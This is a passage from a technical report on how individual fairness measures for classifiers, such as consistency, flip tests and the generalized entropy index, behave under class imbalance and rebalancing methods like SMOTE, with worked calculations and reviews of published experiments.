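which depends only on the number of acceptances. Using plain score differences as the distance, A and B both break the condition for 12 of the 28 pairs. The measure distinguished them above only because the regulator had multiplied the distances by ten, which put many of the pairs at least 1 apart. An auditor who calculates this share with an unsuitable scale may believe they are measuring individual fairness when they are only measuring the acceptance rate.

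### Whether real classifiers differ in this way

The argument proves that most individual-level measures cannot be calculated from the confusion matrix, but it does not show how much they vary among classifiers people would use in practice. Most of the 140 trillion sets of decisions look random and would be hard to produce with a sensible model.

Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) prove a related result in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*. They define ambiguity as the share of people who get conflicting decisions from a set of models. If each model is wrong about a share ε of people, there are always *m* models that satisfy accuracy equality exactly and still have an ambiguity of *m*ε, up to a maximum of 100%. For example, ten models could each be wrong about a different tenth of the population, with the errors spread evenly over the groups. Everyone would then get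 a conflicting decision from one of them. Exchanging decisions within cells can also give everyone conflicting decisions, with only two classifiers. If one bank accepts exactly half of every cell, another bank can reverse all of those decisions and have the same eight counts.

Long and colleagues also found disagreement among models trained in the usual way. They trained random forests to predict students' performance, changing only the random seed, and then adjusted each model to reduce differences in error rates between groups. Before the adjustment, the models mostly agreed. Afterwards, they had similar accuracy and similar group fairness, but they agreed about roughly half of the students, and for 20% the prediction was about as arbitrary as a coin toss.

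Long and colleagues give an example in which a fairness requirement creates such disagreement. A single cut-off gives the fewest errors, but its average gap in error rates between the groups is 0.15. If the gap is limited to 0.1, two different cut-offs are equally good, and the decision for anyone who falls between them depends on an arbitrary choice.

Ambiguity, however, compares two models' decisions about the same person, so it does not measure individual unfairness, which consistency assesses by comparing one model's decisions about two people. For example, a classifier that accepts both people at 0.8 disagrees with A about four of the eight applicants, but both classifiers have a consistency of 1. The experiments therefore support the claim that similar group results can hide differences in which people are chosen, but they do not show that those choices differ in individual fairness.

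The disagreement is also often smaller. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examined sets of models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates. Two randomly chosen models gave a random person the same prediction 91% of the time, even though the models' weights varied considerably. The models' errors largely overlapped, and they disagreed mainly about people close to the cut-off. This may be partly because all the models were subject to the same restrictions on how a feature could affect the prediction.

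Running the same model on different hardware can change which people it selects. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept a language model's weights, the records and the cut-off fixed, and changed only how precisely the computer multiplied numbers. Out of 204,204 decisions on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission, a less precise setting changed 41 on one graphics processor and 39 on another. Only about 22 of these changes were the same on both. None of the main group fairness tests switched between pass and fail, although in one extra analysis weighted to represent the population, a gap rose from just below the permitted 0.05 to just above it.

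These numbers are tiny and concern people whose scores were almost exactly at the cut-off. Moving a few such people across it would barely change average consistency, even though it would change whether each of them is accepted.

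## What a rare class does to individual-level measures

Consistency, the flip test and the share of pairs that break the Lipschitz condition do not use true labels, so if only one loan applicant in a hundred would repay, that rarity can affect these measures only through the bank's decisions. Such a bank usually accepts very few applicants, which alone brings most individual-level measures close to their perfect values. No published study seems to have calculated the size of this effect, so the figures below are original calculations from the measures' definitions, except where a source is named.

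### How rarity leads to refusing everyone

A classifier that makes as few errors as possible accepts an applicant only if repayment is at least as likely as default. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, write this rule as a sum of two terms. With ρ for the odds of repayment in the whole population, and *q*₁(*x*) and *q*₀(*x*) for how common the features *x* are among repayers and defaulters, the classifier accepts when

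$$\log\rho+\log\frac{q_1(x)}{q_0(x)}\ge 0.$$

At a base rate of 50%, ρ is 1, so the most accurate classifier approves an applicant whose features are at least as common among repayers as among defaulters. At a base rate of 10%, the features must be at least nine times as common among repayers, and at 1%, at least 99 times. Few application forms contain evidence that strong. If none does, the most accurate classifier at a 1% base rate refuses everyone and is right 99% of the time.

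Whether this happens depends on the repayers' features as well as their number. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) uses the term "uniform class imbalance" for data in which the rare class is rare whatever a person's features are. If most repayers instead share some unusual feature, such as large savings, a classifier can confidently accept applicants with that feature even if only 1% of all applicants repay.

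Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025), in *Fair for a few*, found the extreme case in bank fraud data, where the positive class, fraud, makes up 1.1% of the records. They trained five methods on samples with this proportion of fraud. Four of them, including logistic regression and a random forest, flagged nobody.

A classifier that gives everyone the same decision scores perfectly at any base rate, with a consistency of 1, a flip score of 1, no residuals and no pairs that break the Lipschitz condition. Fleisher uses a college that rejects every applicant as a moral counterexample, but when one class is rare, ordinary training can produce the same behaviour unintentionally.

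The generalized entropy index does react, because it uses true labels. If the bank refuses everyone, repayers get a benefit of 0 and defaulters a benefit of 1. With π for the base rate, the mean benefit and the mean squared benefit are both 1 − π, so the index with α = 2 is

$$\mathcal E^2=\frac12\left[\frac{1-\pi}{(1-\pi)^2}-1\right]=\frac12\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

| Share who would repay | Index if the bank refuses everyone | Index if the bank accepts everyone |
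|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.056 |
| 10% | 0.056 | 0.012 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Refusing everyone therefore looks a hundred times less unfair at a base rate of 1% than at 50%, although every repayer is refused in both cases.

A useless classifier can also score better on the index than a useful one. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants would repay, and a bank lends to 8 of them and to 20 defaulters. The index is about 0.010, twice what it would be if the bank refused everyone. Accepting everyone gives the lowest value of the three, because almost everybody gets the same undeserved benefit, even though 990 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong. When errors are few, the index is roughly half the error rate, so a bank that makes more errors than there are repayers will usually score worse than one that refuses everyone.

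In fraud detection the rare class is the undesirable one, so a classifier that always predicts the majority class clears everyone. If 1% of customers are fraudsters and clearance counts as the positive decision, the index for this classifier is again about 0.005.

### Consistency when few people are accepted

Suppose a bank ignores the application forms and accepts each person at random with probability *q*. On average, an accepted applicant got a different decision from a share 1 − *q* of their neighbours, and a refused applicant from a share *q*. The average gap is *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q*, so the expected consistency is

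$$1-2q(1-q).$$

This holds for any number of neighbours and any distance, because a lottery's outcomes don't depend on who is close to whom. The table compares the lottery's consistency with the lowest consistency normally possible and with the share of pairs that break the Lipschitz condition. The last column assumes yes-or-no decisions about 1,000 people whose pairwise distances are all less than 1.

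| Share accepted | Expected consistency of a lottery | Lowest consistency | Pairs breaking the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 18% |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 2% |

An example shows where the lowest value comes from. A bank accepts 10 of 1,000 applicants, and none of the ten has another accepted person among their five nearest neighbours. Each of the ten has a gap of 1, for a total of 10. Each is also a neighbour of about five refused applicants, whose gaps of 0.2 each add about another 10. The average gap is about 20/1,000, so consistency is about 0.98, even though every accepted person got a different decision from all five of their nearest neighbours.

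Any choice of ten applicants gives a consistency between 0.98 and 1, unless the accepted people are neighbours of unusually many others. If each were a neighbour of 20 people, consistency would be 0.95. The difference between 0.985 and 0.995 is half the range from 0.98 to 1, but the same difference would mean very little for a bank that accepts half its applicants.

The Proportional Consistency Score (PCS), which Waller and colleagues designed to show what an average hides, has the same weakness. In the example, the ten accepted applicants have personal scores of 0, and their fifty refused neighbours have scores of 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, PCS is 0.99, because only the ten who got loans fall below the threshold. The fifty refused neighbours count as consistently treated, even though they closely resemble a successful applicant.

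Pérez-Peralta and colleagues use a 99th-percentile measure. When decisions are yes or no, a pair's ratio is above zero only if the two people get opposite decisions. A bank that accepts five of 1,000 applicants produces 4,975 such pairs out of 499,500, just under 1%. The measure is therefore 0, its lowest possible value, whichever five people the bank accepts.

The flip test has a similar limit. A decision can change only for someone the bank accepts before or after their attribute is changed. If the bank accepts 1% of people in each case, the score cannot fall below 0.98.

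Zhao and Ng's results in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* show how this complicates comparisons between datasets. With five neighbours, their ordinary model had a consistency of 0.893 on the Adult income data and 0.880 on COMPAS. About 24% of people in Adult are high earners, and about 45% of defendants in COMPAS reoffended. If each model made positive predictions about that often, random predictions at the same rate would have scored 0.64 on Adult and 0.50 on COMPAS. On that assumption, the COMPAS model is further above chance despite its lower consistency, covering about 76% of the distance from the chance score to 1, compared with about 71% for the Adult model.

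The same effect may explain part of the improvement in consistency that Zhao and Ng obtained on COMPAS by penalising residuals. Their strongest penalty also reduced the average difference between comparable people's predicted probabilities from 0.280 to 0.089. As predictions move closer together, they probably settle near the overall reoffending rate of 45%. That is below a cut-off of 0.5, so the model may have predicted that almost no one would reoffend.

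### Small chances and the choice of distance

A bank that uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions has to choose how to measure a difference in treatment. The two distances that Dwork and colleagues proposed give similar results for common outcomes and very different ones for rare outcomes:

| Two people's chances | Total variation | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
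| 0.01 and 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.39 |

The relative distance in the second row is log 4, because one person's chance is four times the other's. If a regulator sets the distance between the two people in each row at 0.1, both rows satisfy the Lipschitz condition under total variation, but only the first does under the relative distance. Under the relative distance, if one person's chance is 0.01, the other's can be at most about 0.011.

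Total variation can therefore leave rare outcomes almost unprotected. If nobody's chance of a loan is above 0.05, no two people's chances differ by more than 0.05, so the condition places no limit on how the bank treats two people who are a distance of 0.05 or more apart. The same applies to rare harms, so one customer could be four times as likely as a very similar one to face a fraud investigation.

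The relative distance protects against this but is harder to estimate from decisions. If two kinds of applicant have acceptance chances of 0.01 and 0.04, an auditor who sees 100 decisions about each expects one acceptance in the first group and four in the second. One extra acceptance in the first group would double its estimated chance and halve the ratio between the two estimates, from 4 to 2.

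Zhao and Ng have two versions of their residual. One averages the neighbours' predicted probabilities, and the other averages their log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which spreads out probabilities close to 0. For four neighbours at 0.01 and one at 0.5, the first average is about 0.11 and the second about 0.025. Both versions then take the plain difference between this average and the person's own probability, so someone at 0.04 whose neighbours are all at 0.01 has a residual of at most 0.03. That would count as a violation at the tolerances of 0.005 and 0.001 that Zhao and Ng use in their main comparison on Adult, but not at the 0.05 they use for salary predictions.

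### Fewer neighbours from the rare class

Rarity also changes who a person's neighbours are. If a share *p* of the people around a repayer would also repay, a repayer with *k* neighbours has *kp* fellow repayers among them on average. For five neighbours:

| Share of repayers nearby | Average number among five neighbours | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 97% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 41% |
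| 1% | 0.05 | 5% |

The same product appears in research on accuracy. *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification* (2023) finds that when errors on the two classes count equally, nearest-neighbour classifiers approach the best possible rule only if *k* times the rare class's probability is large enough. If 1% of people repay, a repayer needs 100 neighbours to have one fellow repayer among them on average, and the hundredth nearest person may not be very similar to the repayer.

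Correct decisions can look unfair when members of a rare class have few neighbours of the same class. Suppose a bank can identify the ten repayers among 1,000 applicants and accepts only them. If the repayers are scattered among defaulters, consistency is about 0.98, the worst value possible at that acceptance rate. If they are clustered so that each repayer's five nearest neighbours are also repayers, consistency is about 1, although the bank's decisions are correct in both cases. For a scattered repayer, consistency mainly measures agreement with decisions about defaulters, so the bank can improve its score by refusing that repayer.

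The first bank arguably deserves its lower score if the metric includes everything relevant to the loan, because the bank gives opposite decisions to people who look alike. If the bank distinguishes repayers using relevant information that the metric leaves out, the low score is a fault in the metric.

Comparing repayers only with each other would avoid the problem, but the people compared would be further apart. If 1,000 applicants are spaced evenly on a line of length 1 and every second one would repay, each repayer's nearest fellow repayer is 0.002 away. If only ten would repay, also evenly spaced, the distance is 0.1. Under total variation, the Lipschitz condition lets two neighbouring repayers' chances of approval differ by up to 0.2 percentage points in the first case and 10 points in the second.

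Measures with a fixed radius can miss the rare class altogether. Zhao and Ng's coverage on Adult is 98.5%. At that level, a class that makes up 1% of a population could fall entirely within the uncovered 1.5%, and all its members would then have a residual of 0.

Zhao and Ng also point out that a person's residual can change when the comparison population changes, even if the person's prediction does not. This matters when researchers discard members of the common class to balance a dataset. If a bank accepts ten of 1,000 applicants at random, the expected consistency is 0.98. If researchers then delete 980 of the refused applicants at random, ten accepted and ten refused people remain, and the expected consistency falls to 0.47, although the bank has not changed any decisions. Ma and colleagues avoid this kind of distortion in group fairness by always evaluating a classifier on the original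 population, whatever data they trained it on.

### Experiments on rebalancing

The usual remedy for a rare class is to add examples of it to the training data. The best-known method is SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique. It picks a member of the rare class and one of that person's nearest neighbours within the class, and creates an artificial person at a random point on the line between them. When the class is thinly spread, the two may be far apart, so an artificial repayer can end up among real defaulters. Experiments are needed to show how this affects the treatment of similar people, but most have measured only group fairness.

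*Bias in Machine Learning Software* (2021) found that ordinary class balancing usually improves a model's performance but damages group fairness, because SMOTE balances the classes while making the protected groups less balanced. Its alternative, Fair-SMOTE, makes all four combinations of class and group the same size.

*Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning* (Dablain, Krawczyk and Chawla, 2022) reports a similar result. With a support vector machine on Adult, SMOTE raised balanced accuracy from 0.71 to 0.80 but also raised the average gap between men and women in true and false positive rates from 0.19 to 0.31. Their own method, which balances the classes within each group, reduced this gap to about 0.02 with a balanced accuracy of 0.79.

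Dablain and colleagues argue that fairness and class imbalance are two sides of the same problem, but they study only group fairness because suitable similarity metrics are hard to find. They also combined their method with Sensitive Subspace Robustness, an existing training method for individual fairness, but evaluated the combination only on group measures. When they made the data more imbalanced, some of the fairness methods they compared produced classifiers that put everyone in one class. Some group measures were undefined for those classifiers, while consistency would have been 1.

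*Measuring fairness of synthetic oversampling on credit datasets* also reports no individual-level measure. It examined gender bias in four datasets using statistical parity and equal opportunity. Oversampling affected fairness more when the classifier was weak and, according to the study, can amplify bias or even create it. Ma and colleagues' theory for synthetic data covers only equal opportunity.

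Yalcin and colleagues studied what they call doubly imbalanced data, in which both a class and a group are rare. In their fraud data, 1.1% of records were fraudulent and about 4% of customers belonged to the older group. They measured fairness by dividing the share of older customers flagged for fraud by the share of younger customers flagged. Values from 0.8 to 1.2 counted as acceptable. This ratio is undefined for the four methods that flagged nobody.

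One of the four was Learning Fair Representations, which Zemel and colleagues introduced in the same paper as the consistency score. Yalcin and colleagues did not calculate that score. When half of the training records were fraudulent, the method did flag people, and the ratio was 1.18 whether or not the age groups were also balanced. Yalcin and colleagues conclude that the method works best when both the classes and the age groups are balanced, but these figures show no benefit from balancing age.

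The published recall and accuracy imply that the retrained method flagged about 28% of customers. Flagging customers at random at that rate would give an expected consistency of about 0.60, compared with 1 for a classifier that flags nobody. A fall in consistency after rebalancing would therefore not by itself show that the method had become less fair to individuals.

The ordinary classifiers in the same experiment are harder to assess. After balancing, logistic regression had an accuracy of 76%, and 77% of the people it flagged were fraudsters. If only 1.1% of the people tested had been fraudsters, the same error rates would have put the share of fraudsters among those flagged at only about 3%. The test data for these classifiers was therefore presumably balanced as well.

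### Two experiments with flip tests

*Evaluating the Impact of Situation Testing on SMOTE-Based Sampling Techniques*, by Heidarpour Shahrezaei, Mc Daid and Loughran, came closer to measuring individual fairness. Situation testing began as a way to detect discrimination by employers, in which two testers with matching qualifications but a different race or sex apply for the same job. The machine learning version runs a flip test on each training record, deletes the records whose prediction changes, and retrains the model on the rest.

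They applied this procedure after six SMOTE-based sampling methods, using ten datasets and five kinds of classifier. They scored the results on group measures, but they also reported the share of records deleted, which is in effect a flip rate. These are the percentages for logistic regression when the sampling took two protected attributes into account:

| Sampling before the test | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit | Heart disease | Students |
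|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 22 | 24 | 12 | 10 |
| Equal class ratios in every group, random selection | 2 | 20 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Equal class ratios, selection weighted towards the decision boundary | 27 | 47 | 1 | 20 | 27 |
| All subgroups the same size (Fair-SMOTE) | 2 | 11 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

On Adult, the second and fourth approaches each reduced the flip rate from 12% to 2%. The second apparently leaves the rare class rare and only removes the gap in base rates between groups, which suggests that this gap, rather than rarity, caused most of the flips on Adult. Sex and race are less useful as predictors once both groups have the same share of high earners. Selecting records close to the decision boundary more than doubled the flip rate on Adult, probably because predictions near the boundary change easily.

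Heidarpour Shahrezaei and colleagues list COMPAS, where the deletions were largest, as having 55% positives, so rarity cannot explain that result. They nevertheless describe the dataset as highly imbalanced. The rates also come from training data, which includes artificial people, and they report no flip rate for the retrained models on new data. On the original data, situation testing usually improved group fairness and often reduced balanced accuracy. After sampling, its effects on group fairness were mixed.

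*Continuous Fair SMOTE* (Lammers, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) adapts Fair-SMOTE to data that arrives one record at a time, and reports a flip measure for the final classifiers. On Adult, changing a person's recorded sex altered 0.83% of predictions with the adapted method, CFSMOTE, and 1.14% with an ordinary SMOTE for data streams. The results varied by about 0.3 percentage points between runs, so this difference is weak evidence that CFSMOTE reduces flips.

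They also compared CFSMOTE with two earlier methods on the KDD Census data, where 6.2% of people are high earners. FAHT is a decision tree that uses statistical parity in choosing how to split the data, but it does not adjust for a rare class. FABBOO adjusts for class imbalance and moves its decision boundary to meet a chosen group fairness criterion. The second and fourth columns of figures below are calculated from the published recall, balanced accuracy and flip rates.

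| Method | High earners recognised | People predicted to be high earners | Predictions that change | Changes per 100 predicted high earners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAHT | 20% | 2.0% | 0.17% | 9 |
| CFSMOTE | 80% | 17.8% | 1.70% | 10 |
| FABBOO, equal opportunity | 69% | 11.7% | 4.27% | 36 |
| FABBOO, statistical parity | 72% | 14.7% | 11.27% | 76 |

FAHT has by far the best flip score, a tenth of CFSMOTE's. Lammers and colleagues suggest that FAHT avoids splitting on sex, and separately note that it mostly learns the common class. Learning mostly the common class may be enough to explain FAHT's lead over CFSMOTE. FAHT predicts that only 2% of people are high earners, and relative to the number of high earners each method predicts, its predictions change almost as often as CFSMOTE's.

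Both versions of FABBOO predict fewer high earners than CFSMOTE does, but their predictions change much more often, so rarity does not explain their results in the same way. The version that enforces statistical parity does worst, which fits the earlier finding that equalising rates between groups can require treating similar people differently. CFSMOTE also has an advantage in this comparison, because it discards training records that fail a flip test.

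The four methods differ in too many ways for the experiment to isolate the effect of a rare class. Isolating it would require training the same classifier at several class ratios while keeping the base rates of men and women equal, as Brzezinski and colleagues did for the group criteria.

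## Methods for studying individual-level measures under class imbalance

No published study seems to have varied the class ratio under controlled conditions and recorded the effect on an individual-level measure. *Uncertainty-based Fairness Measures* (2023) comes closest. It reports consistency close to 1 on the Adult data and suggests that the classifier memorises high earners because they are so rare, and therefore makes very confident predictions about them. This explanation is a guess, because the paper did not compare different ratios. A low rate of positive predictions could also raise consistency without memorisation, though probably not to 1, since random predictions at Adult's rate of high earners would score only 0.64.

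To settle such questions, a study would have to specify how people are distributed relative to one another, which similarity metric applies, and how the rare class became rare. Enumerating confusion matrices requires none of this information. The worked examples below are original calculations.

### Different ways to make a class rare

Suppose 1,000 applicants are spread evenly along a line of length 1, and every second one would repay. A researcher who wants repayers to make up 10% of the data can delete most of them, add artificial defaulters, or define repayment more strictly, for example by counting only people who never miss a deadline. If everyone remains evenly spread, the results are:

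| Data | People | Others within 0.005 of a person | Repayers within 0.005 | Gap between one repayer and the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 50% repayers | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 0.002 |
| 444 repayers deleted | 556 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 0.018 |
| 4,000 defaulters added | 5,000 | 50 | 5 | 0.002 |
| Stricter definition | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.010 |

Repayers are 10% of the data in each of the last three rows, so a person's five nearest neighbours include 0.5 repayers on average. A measure with a fixed radius would give different results across these rows, because the three methods change the data in different ways. Deleting repayers leaves the remaining ones farther apart, adding defaulters keeps the distances between repayers the same but puts more defaulters around them, and the stricter definition changes only the labels.

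Raising the bank's cut-off makes acceptances rarer without changing how many applicants would repay. But consistency doesn't depend on true labels, so a higher cut-off may reproduce much of what looks like an effect of class imbalance. As a control, a researcher can take a classifier trained on balanced data and raise its cut-off until it accepts as few people as one trained on imbalanced data. If the two then have the same consistency, the acceptance rate is enough to explain the change in consistency.

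SMOTE also alters neighbourhoods. It places each artificial repayer on the line between two real ones, so the nearer of them is at most half that line's length away. Raising the number of repayers from 56 to 500 creates about eight artificial repayers for each real one, so a person's five nearest neighbours could all be artificial. Consistency would then partly measure whether the classifier treats people like blends of themselves and somebody else. Researchers can avoid this by including the artificial people in training but measuring consistency only among real people.

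A finding about one of these procedures therefore may not hold for another, and class imbalance has several effects on a measure.

### Changing one thing at a time

In *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) separated two such influences in recommender systems, which suggest films, music or videos. Their measure, Pairwise User unFairness (PUF), multiplies the difference in how useful two users' recommendations are by how similar the users are, then averages the result over pairs. A score of 0 means perfect fairness under this measure.

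The first experiment varied how useful the recommendations were. Every user began with as many relevant items as possible, and at each step another 10% of users got only irrelevant ones, until no list contained a relevant item. Unfairness was expected to peak halfway, when only half the users were well served. PUF and the standard deviation of usefulness both rose and fell as expected. The Gini index, a measure of inequality, mostly kept rising as recommendations got worse. An older measure called UF, which compares the items that similar users receive, hardly changed.

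Next they kept one recommender's real lists and replaced the similarities between users with artificial ones, drawn from distributions with varying skew. PUF fell as more pairs became dissimilar, while the standard deviation stayed the same because it doesn't depend on similarity. Finally, they matched the most similar pairs with the smallest differences in usefulness, and then with the largest. PUF was close to 0 in the first case and nearly 0.2 in the second, while UF stayed at about 0.8 in both.

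The same design would work for lending. A researcher could first state how a good measure should respond, then vary who is similar to whom while holding the decisions fixed, and finally vary the decisions while holding the similarities fixed.

Those expectations contain a judgement, however, because Rampisela and colleagues count a system that gives nobody anything relevant as perfectly fair. They compared seven recommenders on four real datasets. On one dataset, a collection of short videos, an item-based recommender put a relevant video in the top ten for only 4% of users, compared with 12% for a user-based one. The item-based recommender still had the best PUF score, for the same reason that a bank that refuses everyone has perfect consistency.

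### What to record

The eight properties that Brzezinski and colleagues defined for group measures provide a list of things to test. Three of them, IR symmetry, GR symmetry and perfect fairness stability, apply to individual-level measures as they stand. Four others can be restated, and one has no counterpart for most measures:

| Property | Individual-level version |
|---|---|
| Immunity to IR changes | Same distribution at every IR, for a stated way of changing it |
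| Immunity to GR changes | Same distribution at every GR, for a stated metric |
| Resolution stability | Same range and number of possible values at every IR and GR |
| Fairness symmetry | None for measures without a sign |
| Undefined values | When the formula divides by zero, or a person has nobody to be compared with |

Fairness symmetry, which means that a measure's distribution is symmetric around zero, does not carry over to consistency because consistency has no sign and only shows how far a classifier falls short of 1. The residual in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* is signed before Zhao and Ng take its absolute value, so fairness symmetry could apply to the signed residual.

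Some properties of the measures follow from their formulas. A measure is IR-symmetric if it has the same distribution at IR and 1 − IR. Consistency meets part of this requirement, because reversing every decision leaves its score unchanged. The generalized entropy index changes under the same reversal, because it assigns different benefits to false positives and false negatives.

Most of the properties refer to a distribution, and which distribution to use is less obvious. Brzezinski and colleagues treated all confusion matrices as equally likely. For the consistency measure, the distribution could come from shuffled decisions, resampled data or simulated populations, and a measure might have a property under one of these but not another.

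### Shuffling decisions

The method closest to enumeration shuffles the decisions among people with the same group and true label, while keeping the people, their labels and their neighbours fixed. This leaves the confusion matrix unchanged. A researcher calculates consistency after each shuffle and compares the classifier's actual score with the results. In the earlier example with eight applicants, four arrangements are possible, of which two give a consistency of 1 and two give 0.5.

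The average over all shuffles needs no simulation. For yes-or-no decisions, consistency is the average share of neighbours who got the same decision, so its expected value is the average chance of agreement over all links between neighbours. If two neighbours belong to different cells with acceptance rates *a* and *b*, that chance is

$$ab+(1-a)(1-b).$$

In the eight-person example, each repayer's nearest neighbour is a repayer in the other group. The bank accepts half the repayers in each group, so the chance that neighbouring repayers receive the same decision is 0.5. Neighbouring defaulters always receive the same decision because the bank refuses them all. The average score is 0.75, halfway between the two possible scores.

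With *C* for the actual consistency and *C*₀ for this average, the ratio

$$\frac{C-C_0}{1-C_0}$$

gives the classifier's position between chance and perfection. Suppose two banks both have a consistency of 0.985, one accepting half its applicants and the other 1%. If acceptance is unrelated to the cells, *C*₀ is about 0.50 for the first bank and 0.98 for the second. The ratio is then 0.97 for the first and only 0.24 for the second.

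Shuffling works poorly in two situations. If every decision is correct, each cell contains only acceptances or only refusals, so there is nothing to shuffle and the ratio is 0 or undefined. When repayers are rare, the shuffles mostly rearrange defaulters. If a bank accepts 8 of 10 repayers and 20 of 990 defaulters, then, ignoring groups, there are only 45 ways to choose the accepted repayers but about 10<sup>41</sup> ways to choose the accepted defaulters. Shuffling only the repayers would focus the test on them, but the smallest possible p-value would then be 1/45.

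Shuffled decisions are also a poor guide to how trained models behave. They provide a baseline, but researchers have to train real classifiers to compare with it.

### Resampling real data

The experiment on Adult by Brzezinski and colleagues could be repeated with consistency added to the results. The main decision is how to choose each person's neighbours. The consistency function in AIF360 finds them within the set of people it is given, so deleting some people changes the neighbours of the rest. Zhao and Ng also find neighbours within the test data, but they describe an alternative for judging one new person at a time, which links each new person to a fixed reference population using the same distance measure and radius.

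Class imbalance can affect an individual-level measure by changing the classifier's decisions and by changing which neighbours each person is compared with. Ordinary resampling changes both at once, but two experiments would separate the effects. To isolate the effect on decisions, a researcher could train classifiers at several class ratios and test them all on the same people with the same neighbours. To isolate the effect on comparisons, the researcher could keep one trained classifier and test it on samples with different ratios, finding new neighbours in each sample.

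For measures with a radius, the researcher also has to decide whether to hold constant the radius or the share of pairs it links as the class ratio changes. When Zhao and Ng widened the radius on Adult, the mean residual in the version of their method that averages log-odds rose from 0.25 to 0.46. A researcher who adjusted the radius at each class ratio could easily mistake a change of this size for an effect of imbalance.

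A study also needs to separate the effect of a class being rare from the effect of having few examples of it. If the sample size stays at 1,000, lowering IR from 0.5 to 0.05 also reduces the number of repayers from 500 to 50, and a classifier trained on 50 repayers would probably be worse at any ratio. A second series with 50 repayers in samples of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 would show what happens when the share of repayers changes but their number does not. The total sample size would vary in that series, so neither series is sufficient alone.

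### Looking inside the rare class

Even a well-designed experiment can hide what happens to small parts of the minority class. Bellinger, Corizzo and Japkowicz (2023) tested this for measures of accuracy in *Performance Estimation bias in Class Imbalance with Minority Subconcepts*. They merged the classes in each of 16 multi-class datasets into two, so that they knew which original class each example came from, and made each successive part of the minority class half the size of the one before. Then they trained random forests and asked whether the overall score reflected performance on the largest part or the smallest.

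Across the datasets, the overall AUC correlated at 0.975 with the AUC for the largest part and at 0.548 with the AUC for the smallest. Giving more weight to examples from small parts changed these correlations to 0.900 and 0.656. The usual remedies for class imbalance, including SMOTE and random over- and undersampling, widened the gap between the unweighted correlations from about 0.4 to about 0.7.

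Bellinger and colleagues interpret the gap as a bias towards the largest part, but small samples may cause some of it. In one dataset, 15 minority examples are divided among eight parts, so the smallest part has at most one example. A score based on so few examples is mostly noise and would correlate weakly with any other score. Bellinger and colleagues also suggest that the remedies may make classifiers worse on the smallest part, but a lower correlation means only that two scores move together less closely.

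Their design would suit consistency well, since consistency is also an average over everyone. Suppose 990 defaulters have a mean consistency of 0.99, eight repayers with salaries have a mean of 0.6, and two self-employed repayers have a mean of 0. The overall average is 0.985. Giving the three subgroups equal weight lowers it to 0.53, but the result then depends heavily on two people. Reporting the three scores separately, with the number of people behind each, would be more informative than either average. Ben-David and colleagues likewise adapt scores of individual unfairness to show how harm is distributed between subgroups.

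### Simulated populations

In a simulation, researchers draw artificial people from distributions they choose, so they can generate as many repayers as they need and know everyone's true probability of repayment. *Debiasing classifiers* (2020) used simulation to study a group measure. It generated 20,000 people at a time, varying the share of positives and the share of the protected group separately. The measure's spread across repeated runs was roughly inversely proportional to the protected group's share, so halving that share roughly doubled the spread, whereas ordinary sampling error would have grown by only about 41%.

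A simple model shows what the method could reveal about individual fairness. Give defaulters scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and repayers scores from one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. With π for the base rate, the cut-off that makes the fewest errors is

$$1+\tfrac12\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

The table counts people as close if they are within 0.05 of the cut-off, where almost identical applicants can get opposite decisions.

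| Share who would repay | Cut-off | Applicants accepted | All applicants close to the cut-off | Accepted applicants close to the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 50% | 2.4% | 2% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 6.2% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 0.15% | 0.03% | 11% |

As repayers become rarer, the share of all applicants who are close to the cut-off falls by a factor of about 70, so individual fairness appears to improve when averaged over everyone. Among accepted applicants, however, the share who barely passed rises from 2% to 11%. A study that reported only the average over all applicants would miss this rise.

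These numbers depend on the assumption of normal distributions. If most repayers were in a separate cluster far above the cut-off, few accepted applicants would be near the cut-off at any base rate. A simulation can show that an effect is possible and identify its cause, but measuring how often the effect occurs requires real data.

### Confidence intervals and sample sizes

None of these methods addresses how certain an auditor can be about a single classifier. *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness* (2020) and *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021) provide confidence intervals and tests for a quantity they call the audit value. The 2021 paper defines it as

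$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{\ell(f(\Phi(x,y)),\,y)}{\ell(f(x),\,y)}\right].$$

Here ℓ is the classifier's loss, a penalty for wrong or unconfident predictions. Φ replaces each person with a similar one for whom the classifier does worse. A value of 1 means the replacement makes no difference, and higher values mean that similar people can get much worse predictions. If *S*<sub>*n*</sub> is the average ratio in a sample of *n* people and *V*<sub>*n*</sub> is the standard deviation of the ratios, the 95% confidence interval is *S*<sub>*n*</sub> ± 1.96 *V*<sub>*n*</sub>/√*n*. An auditor can conclude that a system exceeds a permitted level δ if a one-sided version of the interval lies entirely above δ.

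The guarantee applies to large samples, and a large sample may still contain few members of the rare class. If the ratios have a standard deviation of 2, an audit of 10,000 applicants has a margin of error of 0.04. If only 100 of those applicants would repay, the margin for repayers alone is 0.39.

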